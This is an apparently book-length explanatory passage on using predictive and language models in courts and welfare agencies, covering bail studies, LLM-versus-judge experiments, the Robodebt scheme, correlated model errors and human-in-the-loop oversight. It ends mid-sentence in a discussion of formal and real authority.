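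Administrative agencies have the same gap in their data, for example when fraud records cover only investigated claims. A benefits office can find out how people fared on disability support, but it rarely learns whether those it refused were able to work. A tax office can partly solve the problem by auditing some returns at random. But a court can hardly release defendants at random, and a child-protection agency cannot leave children in danger to observe the outcome.

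### The New York bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018) is the best-known attempt to deal with this problem. It is now mostly of historical interest, but it shaped the debate over whether models judge better than officials. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on records of arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. New York law requires judges to decide on bail by the risk of flight alone, so the decision is an unusually pure case of prediction.

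Kleinberg and colleagues could compare the model with judges because chance largely determined which judge heard a case, and some judges released many more people than others. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each hear 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 135 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 110 miss court. The model then selects for jail the 100 people with the highest scores among the lenient judge's 900. If 45 of those 100 missed court, only 90 of the remaining 800 did, compared with 110 of the strict judge's 800. This comparison requires no guesses about how jailed people would have behaved, because one judge or the other released everyone in it. However, it can test only the jailing of additional people, not the release of anyone the lenient judge jailed.

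The model outperformed the stricter judges on this kind of test. The study's best-known figures come from a broader simulation in which a court released people strictly in order of the model's ranking. The court could have cut crime (here mainly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. These figures are less reliable than the comparison between judges because the simulation had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, based on released defendants with similar recorded characteristics.

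Some of the judges may also have had aims other than preventing flight. Posner and Saran (2026) point out in *Judge AI* that many New York judges considered public safety and the seriousness of the charge, which the bail law excluded. A model that predicts only flight will naturally do so better than these judges. Kleinberg and colleagues anticipated this objection and reported that, in the simulation, violent crime would also have fallen and the court could have reduced racial disparities in jailing at the same time.

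Later work was less encouraging on race. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) developed a way to compare Black and white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave if released. This is difficult because nobody can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. In New York data, they found that an algorithm could favour white defendants even without race among its inputs. This does not strictly contradict the earlier result, because a court can jail fewer Black defendants overall and still treat them worse than white defendants who pose the same risk.

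The original finding on accuracy has held up rather well. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) reports that the criminal justice system already made wide use of algorithms in some form by 2021, so researchers could study judges who saw a recommendation and departed from it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) did this for bail. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' override decisions were no better than random. The remaining judges did better than the algorithm, so useful information that the algorithm lacks does exist, but most judges either did not have it or misread it.

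### Language models beside judges

A legal ruling has no later outcome to check, so researchers who compare a language model with a judge cannot count correct predictions. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran therefore reused experiments in which other researchers had given real judges the same case while varying the law and the facts.

Posner and Saran (2025) began with a war-crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had put to 31 US federal judges and, later, 91 law students. A military chief had supplied an army that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether a conviction required that he had directed his help specifically at the crimes. Half the participants received a precedent under which the conviction should stand, and half received one that pointed to reversal. The defendant either was remorseful and later worked for reconciliation, or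 was unrepentant and publicly ridiculed the tribunal. His later conduct had no obvious bearing on the legal question.

GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. When the defendant was sympathetic and precedent supported upholding the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it every time, compared with about 91% of the students and 40% of the judges. Across all versions, a precedent for reversal made GPT-4o about 22 percentage points less likely to uphold the conviction, while the defendant's character made little difference. The judges, by contrast, were 35 points more likely to uphold the conviction of an unsympathetic defendant, and precedent had no reliable effect on them.

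None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Posner and Saran suspect this is why GPT-4o ignored it. A language model learns law from opinions and textbooks, which present judges as rule-followers and omit their other motives. Prompts did not easily change GPT-4o's behaviour. When Posner and Saran told it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should consider it too, it mentioned the defendant's good works and dismissed them as irrelevant.

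The result is less general than the first version of the paper suggested. Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with newer models, and four of the eight model settings that could handle the full case file showed some reaction to sympathy. One of the four, a setting of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reacted in the opposite direction and upheld more convictions for the sympathetic man. Gemini 3 Pro showed no reaction. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the sympathetic details because it received summaries of the longest documents. This is doubtful, because the details were in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

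*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a more ordinary dispute, which Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A woman suffers severe injuries in a friend's car, and the judge has to choose between Kansas law, which caps her compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000, and Nebraska law, which allows the full $750,000. Judges sitting in Wyoming had to apply a fixed rule, the law of the place where the accident happened. Judges in South Dakota had to apply a looser standard, the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which in the experiment meant the state where both friends lived. The experiment also varied where the accident happened and which friend was more likeable, giving eight versions. GPT-5 decided each version 25 times.

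| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Sympathy had no significant effect on either the humans or the models this time. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always chose the state where the friends lived, which was right every time in South Dakota and wrong every time in Wyoming.

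The judges' poor result of 52% depends largely on what counts as an error. If the eight versions count equally, the judges followed the law about 77% of the time under Wyoming's rule and 45% of the time under South Dakota's standard. Posner and Saran doubt that every departure from the standard was a mistake. South Dakota law lists several connections for a judge to weigh, and one judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment were all there. Lawyers would call that discretion, and a judge does not break the law by using it differently from the experimenters.

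Wyoming's rule gives judges no such discretion, but some departed from it as well. Posner and Saran suggest that these judges disliked the cap. Only 31% of judges applied it, although the law called for it in 46% of their cases. The materials described the woman's injuries in gruesome detail, and judges may have thought it unjust to withhold two-thirds of her compensation. They also had only 50 minutes and no clerks, so some of the errors may have been ordinary slips. GPT-5's perfect record is solid evidence that it can apply a legal test to a well-prepared file, but its 200 answers came from repeated runs of one model on one dispute.

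*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The human participants weighed the legal rule against the justice of the particular case, but the models largely did not. When instructed to follow the law, the models mostly ignored justice, and when instructed to decide by justice, they disregarded the rules. Their answers also varied much less than people's. A few words in a public body's prompt may therefore determine whether hardship counts in any of its cases.

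Posner and Saran argue in *Judge AI* that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals, because it decided like the students and nobody thinks students make better judges. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because students may be worse at most of a judge's work and still be better at disregarding a defendant's charm. It is weaker still for a benefits office, where an official has to treat similar claimants the same and may not substitute personal morality for the statute, a principle applied against Somerset County Council over its ban on stag hunting. But many statutes tell officials to consider hardship or the circumstances of the case, and a model that applies the main rule but neglects such an exception gets the law wrong.

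### Reading real case files

The participants in these experiments received agreed facts and the arguments of both sides. Caseworkers first have to find the facts in notes that colleagues wrote in a hurry. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, tested a language model on such notes at a large Canadian child-welfare agency. Most families there have a service plan with activities such as learning to control anger or working with a mediator. The agency worried that some families stayed under supervision too long, and wanted to know whether a model could follow their progress.

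Moon and colleagues took 100 families and 6,031 casenotes. They asked Llama 3.1, in a small version that runs on the agency's own machines and keeps the data private, whether each note indicated progress on, or work towards, an activity in the plan. One researcher also read every note and consulted two colleagues from the agency about the unclear ones. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

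κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the share of notes on which model and researcher agreed and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Length of case | Agreement | Kappa | Irrelevant notes that the model marked as relevant | Relevant notes that it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 0.60 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
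| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 0.55 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 0.40 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 73.0% | 0.47 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

The model did best on short, simple cases, where the agency needed it least. In long cases, it marked too many notes as progress. Families' problems had often changed over the course of these cases. For example, a parent whose plan called for better communication with a child might now be under house arrest and unable to visit. The notes frequently mentioned safety, support and conflict, which sounded like the plan but had nothing to do with its activities.

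Some of the errors came from the set-up. The researchers had removed names to protect the families, so the model could not tell which parent had done something. It also failed to recognise a hospital's initials, or to work out that putting a patient on a "Form 1" concerned her mental health. The model had 8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and a larger one with a glossary would probably avoid many of these mistakes.

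Other disagreements would remain even with a better model. One plan required the agency to engage separated parents with a family mediator, but the parents fought so much that the caseworker reluctantly arranged the children's visits between them herself. Management might not count this as progress on the plan, because mediation was not her job, but caseworkers often do such things to win a family's trust. The researcher could not settle the point by reading more carefully and had to ask the social workers. The "correct" label in such a case is itself an evaluation, so a kappa of 0.40 partly measures how unclear the question was.

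### Is individual judgement worth having for its own sake?

Even if a model judged disability claims more accurately than caseworkers, many people would still want an official to look at the warehouse worker's case. They would argue that she is entitled to a decision about her own circumstances. She can dispute a claim that she is able to stand all day, but she can hardly dispute a statistic about how 100 other people with bad backs fared.

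Posner made a related argument in a lecture in April 2026. He wanted a person to decide cases that could go either way. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* quotes him as saying, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." A coin flip is equally accurate whoever does it, but a human judge belongs to an institution, and the public can criticise the judge and argue over who gets appointed next.

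Officials generalise too. The caseworker draws on what he knows about other people's backs and jobs when he takes the long rest after a walk as a sign that the claimant cannot hold a job. Without such generalisations, he could conclude nothing from the physiotherapist's letter. The official who saw the student's car also relied on a generalisation, to make a prediction from a single fact. In the same lecture, Posner himself described finding patterns across recurring facts as a core part of legal reasoning that AI does very well. An official's generalisations are also harder to check than a model's, because he seldom writes them down and may not know that he has them.

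This reply refutes the idea that officials judge people as individuals while models judge them as members of groups. A narrower difference remains, because a caseworker can decide that a fact matters after coming across it, while a predictive model can use only the facts its developers listed beforehand. The value of that freedom depends on the question. The bail overrides suggest that most judges use it badly when predicting who will miss court. The bail evidence is of little help in assessing its value when an official decides whether the guideline on walking is unfair to this claimant, because that decision has no outcome to score. Language models narrow the difference further, since they can take account of an unexpected fact in a letter, although Katz and Zamir's results suggest that they may not give it enough weight to override a rule.

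Courtney Cox, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks the debate over a right to a human decision has overlooked how often judges are uncertain about what they ought to do. They then struggle to explain their decisions just as machines do, as Frazier and Cox (2026) discuss in *Scaling Laws*, a law and technology podcast. Having a human decide therefore does not guarantee a reasoned answer to the claimant's question. At the child-welfare agency, caseworkers usually handled such doubts by talking them over with colleagues and supervisors. An agency that takes its finding straight from a model loses that conversation unless it makes somebody responsible for recognising doubtful cases and raising them for discussion.

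## Errors across many cases: scattered human mistakes and repeated machine mistakes

A disability office that decides 10,000 claims a year will get some wrong, whether it uses caseworkers or a model. Most comparisons report only the share of wrong decisions, but it also matters whether the mistakes have unrelated causes or a single shared cause.

### Bias and noise

Statisticians divide error into bias and noise. Bias is the average error, or how far decisions are too high or too low overall. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases.

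Suppose five officials each work out the same overpayment, which is really 1,000 euros, and arrive at 700, 900, 1,100, 1,300 and 1,500. Their average is 1,100, so the bias is 100. The figures scatter around that average with a standard deviation of about 283, which is the noise. If xᵢ is each official's figure, x̄ the average and t the true amount, then

mean of (xᵢ − t)² = (x̄ − t)² + mean of (xᵢ − x̄)²

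or, in words,

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

There is no third term because deviations from an average always add up to zero. For the five officials, the sum is 10,000 + 80,000 = 90,000.

A program that returns 1,300 every time has no noise and a bias of 300, so its mean squared error is also 90,000. By this measure the program is as bad as the officials, but it affects claimants differently. The officials undercharge two claimants in five and overcharge the other three, one of them by 500 euros, while the program overcharges everyone by 300.

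If one official overcharges a claimant and another undercharges her neighbour, the errors may cancel out on average, but the claimant is still overcharged, and both people were legally entitled to equal treatment. An agency can measure this noise by giving the same file to several officials and comparing their decisions. It does not need to know the right answer, as it would to measure bias.

### Refugee roulette

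The best-known evidence of noise in public decisions comes from *Refugee Roulette* (Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag, 2007), a study of American asylum cases. An applicant has to convince an immigration judge that he would face persecution at home, for example because of his religion or political opinions. Between January 2000 and August 2004, 40% of applicants nationally won asylum, compared with 54% in San Francisco and 12% in Atlanta. *Oh, to Be Chinese in Orlando*, a Reason magazine article about the study, points out that some of this gap may reflect different applicants, since refugees from China have better chances than refugees from Haiti.

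*Refugee Roulette* stresses that a clerk assigns cases to judges at random, which makes a different mix of applicants a less convincing explanation for differences between judges. *Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience* (Pickens, 2019), a chart drawn from the study, shows that female judges granted asylum in 54% of cases and male judges in 37%. Among judges who had once worked for a non-governmental organisation, the figures were 64% for women and 43% for men. These rates don't show which judges were right, but if men and women heard equivalent cases, a typical female judge and a typical male judge would have disagreed about at least 17 in every 100 applicants. The true figure could be somewhat lower, because some of the gap may come from which cities the women worked in.

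These figures describe the courts of twenty years ago. Temple Law's *Ramji-Nogales Publishes Asylum Adjudication Study* describes a later book in which the same researchers examined 383,000 cases over fourteen years from the Asylum Office of the Department of Homeland Security. In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, Dunn, Sagun and colleagues trained a model that could predict judges' decisions early in a case, and they argued that this predictability may be an injustice in itself. Some of it is harmless because it reflects conditions in the applicant's country, which are a proper ground for the decision, but some may reflect a judge's habits, which are not a proper ground.

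Schoenholtz and his co-authors recommended better training and a more effective and independent appeal body rather than quotas for judges. Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* reports that Stephen Legomsky, an immigration law scholar who replied to the study at the law review's request, also warned against drastic cures. Software would be the most drastic cure, because a fixed program removes noise completely by giving the same result for the same facts, but any mistake in it affects every similar case.

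### Why the same error rate can mean a different risk

Suppose caseworkers and a model each decide 10,000 claims a year and get an average of 5%, or 500, wrong. How far the number of errors in a particular year strays from 500 depends on whether the errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to occur together because the decisions share a cause.

Let Xᵢ be 1 if decision i is wrong and 0 if it is right. If each of N decisions has a probability e of being wrong, each Xᵢ has a variance of e(1 − e). If ρ is the correlation between any two errors, each pair has a covariance of ρ·e(1 − e). The variance of a total is the sum of the N separate variances plus the covariances of all N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so the number of errors has

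variance = N·e(1 − e) + N(N − 1)·ρ·e(1 − e) = N·e(1 − e)·[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With N = 10,000, e = 0.05 and independent errors (ρ = 0), the variance is 475 and the standard deviation is about 22, so the agency can expect about 450 to 550 errors nearly every year. With ρ = 0.1, the term in square brackets rises from 1 to about 1,001, and the standard deviation rises to about 690.

The standard deviation can be larger than the average even though the number of errors cannot fall below zero. This happens if the system makes no mistakes in about two years out of three, and in the remaining year something goes wrong with the model or its data and it makes about 1,450. The average is still 500, and each claimant's risk is still 5% if nobody knows in advance which kind of year it will be. But the agency is much worse off, because a review team large enough for 500 mistakes a year cannot handle 1,450.

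Caseworkers' errors are not independent either. They all read the same guidance, so if the ministry has misread the statute, they will all misapply it. Even a correlation of 0.001 between their errors raises the standard deviation from 22 to about 72. But caseworkers also forget the guidance, interpret it differently and make exceptions, which limits how often they all make the same mistake. Not all of a model's errors are correlated, since it may misjudge different claims for different reasons. The dangerous errors come from something that many cases share, such as a wrong formula, a faulty data feed or a badly worded prompt.

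### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system repeated one error across many cases. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government used the system to reclaim social security payments it believed people should not have received. The system was rule-based and did not use machine learning.

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they earned in each fortnight. The tax office had only the total an employer had reported for a longer period, often the whole financial year. The system divided that total evenly over the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had declared.

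Suppose a woman is unemployed for the first half of the year, correctly declares no income and receives benefits. She then finds a job and earns $26,000 in the remaining 13 fortnights. The system averages her income over all 26 fortnights and records $1,000 of undeclared income for each fortnight she was on benefits. She owes nothing, but receives a demand for repayment. The method works only for people with steady earnings all year. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by an expert who wrote a report for the later inquiry, explains that students are an obvious exception because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

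The government had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. Each year, staff at the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, picked out about 20,000 of the most suspicious files. An officer checked each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 mismatches from three past financial years with as little staff involvement as possible. A royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, later examined the scheme. Its overview, reproduced in the law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), describes how the department stopped gathering evidence itself and made recipients disprove the employer's figure, sometimes for work done five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months.

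Letters went to old addresses. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. Anyone who did not reply, or who confirmed that the annual total was right, could end up with an averaged debt and a 10% penalty. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

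The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Averaging alone could not establish that anyone owed money, although some people turned out to owe as much as the government had collected, or more, once officials recalculated their debts properly.

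### Why the warnings failed

Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A memo to ministers in February 2015 said that new legislation would be needed. By early March, the proposal for cabinet said that no new legislation would be needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely said that the way the government assessed income would stay the same.

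In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week, and public warnings followed. By that Christmas, newspapers were full of stories about plainly wrong debts, and there were reports of a suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the minister explaining what was wrong with averaging. Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics in the media. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, Social Services handed over a new legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or case. It produced the 2014 advice only when the Ombudsman pressed for it, and gave an untrue explanation of why that advice no longer applied. A tribunal rejected averaging in many individual cases, but the department carried on.

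The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it at the beginning of 2017. The Commission also found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the legal position had apparently reversed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* later found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading colleagues who were preparing the cabinet submission and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. The summary cleared Morrison and three others of corrupt conduct.

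In 2021, the Federal Court saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials actually knew the Robodebt scheme was unlawful, and preferred to think of it as a "stuff-up". The Royal Commission later made thousands of new documents public. In June 2026, Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, approved a further $475 million in compensation. The settlement includes payments for people who became mentally ill after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. The government had expected the package of welfare measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years.

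A clerk with a calculator could have reproduced Robodebt's averages, and the flaw can be explained in a sentence or two, so the scheme tells us nothing about the accuracy of predictive models or language models. It does show the danger, which also applies to AI, of using one method on hundreds of thousands of people without anyone looking at their files, and of leaving those people to find the errors. The failure to act on warnings is also relevant to AI, since it had little to do with the technology. A predictive model could be worse in one respect, because lawyers cannot compare a learned pattern with the statute as they did with averaging.

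The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Among other things, it asked agencies to open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts and proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. It also wanted better ways for frontline staff to report problems.

### When many bodies use one model

Robodebt was one department's mistake, but the same error can spread across many organisations if they use the same system. Researchers call this shared use algorithmic monoculture, and the term also covers organisations whose different systems behave alike.

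*The Algorithmic Leviathan*, a philosophical article by Creel and Hellman, argues that a single arbitrary decision need not wrong the person it affects. Human deciders have their own criteria, "some good, some bad, and some arbitrary", and a person who fails one decider's arbitrary test may well pass the next one's. But one algorithm can replace thousands of these deciders. If it misjudges someone, it does so everywhere it is used, and that person may lose access to a whole range of opportunities for no good reason. The same can happen with different algorithms trained on the same data. A check for equal treatment of men and women, or of ethnic groups, might not reveal this, because an algorithm can have equal error rates for every group and still keep failing the same individuals.

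The argument needs some adjustment for government. Only one agency pays disability support, so an applicant whom a caseworker refuses on a whim has nowhere else to apply, with or without AI. Monoculture matters more where several bodies decide separately, as when councils allocate housing or public employers hire staff. Where the law sets a condition, people who do not meet it should be refused everywhere, so refusal by every council is unfair only if the reason is mistaken or arbitrary.

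In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated the problem in hiring. Each firm ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. If all the firms used one model, 75% would get none. When each firm picked a language model at random, about 20% still got none.

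Many of the people in that 20% may have been unsuitable for the job, and human recruiters would also have agreed on many of them. The simulation therefore shows how similar the models' rankings are, but not how many people they exclude by mistake. Kim and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument that monoculture can help applicants on average, because firms hire about as many people as before and applicants with several offers can choose the job they prefer. This advantage doesn't apply to someone applying for a benefit, who has no second offer to choose from.

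### How alike language models' mistakes are

Buying models from different suppliers, or having one model check another, helps an agency avoid monoculture only if the models make different mistakes. Researchers have measured this in several ways.

| Study | Task | How alike the errors were | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions, 71 models | When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time | 33% by chance |
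| Kim and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions, 349 models | 42% of the time | 13% by chance |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | Questions on Colombian law | Models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time | None given |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 568 forecasting questions, three models | Average correlation between errors of 0.77 | 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters |

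Kim and colleagues found that models' mistakes were more alike when the models came from the same company. The mistakes of more accurate models were also more alike, even across companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, but an agency that buys a second one to check the first may find that it misses the same things.

Comparison with chance exaggerates the problem somewhat, because most multiple-choice questions have one wrong answer that is more tempting than the others, and people fall for it too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) attributes many of the shared errors to an attractive wrong option. Its models were still similar enough that a majority vote of 15 did worse than the best one alone. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) includes a human comparison, but takes it from earlier research on other questions, so the gap between 0.77 and 0.1–0.3 is only a rough guide.

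Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out what correlation means for an agency that relies on a second model. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose an agency checks claims with two models, and each accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim only 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within a family of related models, this rises to 4.2%. With 0.26, their average for models from different families, it is 3.3%. Using models from different families therefore reduces undetected errors a little, but still leaves more than three times as many as the agency would expect if it assumed independence.

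In Gorbett and colleagues' own tests of 15 models, the benefit was even smaller. Both models in a pair accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time when they came from different families and 9.8% when they came from the same family. These figures come from readings of the models' internal activity, which were more accurate than their written answers. With another method of measurement, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The researchers conclude that choosing a more accurate checker usually matters more than choosing an unrelated one. The models judged fixed factual claims, which is much simpler than checking a draft decision against a case file.

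### Whether one model gives the same answer twice

Unlike a fixed program, a language model can be noisy. It normally picks each next word partly at random, so it can give different answers about the same file on different runs. This variation was often small in the experiments on judging and budgeting. GPT-5 never departed from the law in the car accident case, and Claude's figures for Spanish pensions hardly changed between runs.

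Changing the wording of a question can affect a model's answer more than repeating the question. In Park's business dilemmas, adding a sentence or two about financial pressure reversed GPT-5 mini's usual recommendation in a quarter of the tests. Gorbett and colleagues asked their models about pairs of opposite statements, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more, and the models sometimes accepted both. Even after a correction for the models' general tendency to say yes, such contradictions accounted for 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written answers. Many of the models were small or older, and the strongest current ones would probably do better on simple arithmetic.

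A model's sensitivity to wording can create both bias and noise in an agency's decisions. The official prompt is the same for every case, so a badly chosen word in it shifts all the decisions together, which creates bias. Claimants describe their problems in their own words, so if the model reacts to phrasing, two people with the same back injury may get different results because one writes better letters. That variation is noise. The agency can test for it by rewriting one file in several ways, keeping the facts the same, and comparing the model's answers. It can do this hundreds of times in an afternoon, whereas officials would notice that they were reading the same case again.

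### Finding and repairing a shared error

Suppose an auditor checks 60 files at random from an agency that gets 5% of its 10,000 decisions wrong. She will find three errors on average, and her chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. If three tired caseworkers made the errors, somebody would have to reread the other 9,940 files to find the rest. If a faulty formula caused them, the agency can correct the formula and search its records for everyone it affected. If a predictive model caused them, the agency can run a corrected version on the old cases and see which results change, provided it kept the original data.

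Australia eventually repaired Robodebt in this way. The government promised to withdraw all debts based on averaging, and had refunded $707.9 million by the 2021 settlement. No comparable operation could find every asylum seeker who lost their case because a clerk happened to assign them a particular judge. But the auditor has to recognise the error, and a Robodebt file looked in order unless someone asked for the payslips.

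The harm done before anyone acts can outweigh this advantage. The old system reviewed 20,000 files a year. At full speed, Robodebt sent that many letters every week, so delay quickly exposed more people. Refunds came too late for those who had already borrowed money, dealt with debt collectors or lost a relative. A shared mistake is probably better than the same number of scattered ones if it is minor and a later payment can fully put it right. It is probably worse if it takes away people's income, unless the agency finds it within days or weeks.

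An agency can limit the harm from a repeated error by starting small. Human Services ran pilots in 2015, but only about 40% of the people in them contacted the department, which strongly suggested that most debts would be based on averages nobody had checked. It then expanded to 20,000 letters a week without properly evaluating the pilots. If staff had collected payslips from even a few hundred people in the pilots and compared them with the averages, they would very likely have found the error while it still affected few people.

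## Dividing decision power: who proposes, who approves and how influence is measured

A common response to repeated machine errors is to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person takes part somewhere between the data and the outcome. The phrase does not specify what that person is allowed to do, which cases she sees or whether her involvement changes anything.

### What "human in the loop" leaves open

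Researchers use "human in the loop" for different arrangements. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses it for a human who carries out a task in place of the AI. In *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026), it means that the AI drives the decisions and people step in only at selected points. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, reserve the term for a process that cannot produce a result without a human contribution. A caseworker who decides every claim herself after looking at a risk score is in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition, but *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System* would class the arrangement as "AI in the loop" instead.

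Baum and Laux's definition is the easiest to test, because one can ask whether decisions would still be issued if the person were absent. If an official must confirm every refusal of benefits, no refusals go out during a week when she is ill. Baum and Laux call her a gate. If refusals instead go out after three days unless she stops them, they go out unchecked during that week. She is then "on the loop" and acts as a switch, though she may have the same screen and files in both cases.

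The answer also depends on which decision one tests. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change but chooses its own route around traffic, so the same driver is a gate for some decisions and a switch for others. Similarly, a benefits official can be a gate for refusals but have no part in payments.

Requiring a person's approval does not make that person a useful check. Baum and Laux point out that someone who has to click "approve" every time, and clicks without thinking, provides no oversight, while a well-prepared supervisor who seldom intervenes may provide a good deal. (The next section covers how officials behave in practice.) Baum and Laux also ask whether the person forms her judgement independently of the system or whether the system shapes it. A judge can weigh a risk score against her own reading of the case, but a doctor who has worked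 for years with a warning system in intensive care may have come to judge danger by the system's criteria, even when he overrides it.

### Four functions, each automated to a different degree

Long before agencies bought predictive models, engineers had a scale for describing shared control. It runs from level 1, where the computer offers no help, to level 10, where it decides everything and ignores the human. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. For Baum and Laux, a gate becomes a switch between these two levels, so this step deserves more attention than the ones before and after it.

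A single number also does not show which part of the work the machine does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Designers can automate each to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. For a disability claim, software might fetch the income and medical records, calculate a score, recommend a refusal and stop the payment.

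Two offices can each automate two of the four functions and end up with very different decisions. In one, software fetches the records and scores the claim, and a caseworker chooses the outcome and writes the letter. She can disagree with the software, but may know nothing about the claimant beyond what it fetched. In the other, a caseworker interviews the claimant and enters the facts, and software chooses the outcome and pays. This caseworker knows the claimant well but has no say in the outcome. Robodebt was highly automated in all four functions, from matching the records to demanding the money.

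Parasuraman and colleagues meant their scheme as a guide for designers, who would judge a design mainly by its effects on human performance. It has a mixed reputation for predicting those effects. Replying to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often fail to match what happens in practice. The scheme remains a good way to describe who does the work, but it does not cover who has the right to decide or whether that right carries any real influence.

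### Formal and real authority

Herbert Simon defined authority as the right to select actions for part or all of an organisation. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. People with formal authority often have little real authority. The president of a country, for example, has formal authority over a vast number of decisions in the executive branch but real authority over only a few.

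They explain the gap by information. A superior can always overrule her subordinate, but if he knows much more about the matter and wants roughly what she wants, she does better to accept his proposal than to pick something worse herself. In their model she finds out the merits of the options with probability E, and he does with probability e. When she is informed, she picks what she likes best. When only he is informed, she approves his proposal. If neither is, nothing happens. The subordinate therefore has real authority in a share of decisions equal to

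(1 − E) × e

Suppose a supervisor has thirty drafts to approve in a day and has time to examine only one in five properly. If the caseworker understands nine in ten of his files, he has real authority over 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the decisions, even though she signs all of them.

Aghion and Tirole do not regard her as lazy. If B is the value to her of the best option, and α (between 0 and 1) measures how well the subordinate's favourite option serves her aims, her expected benefit before the cost of her own effort is

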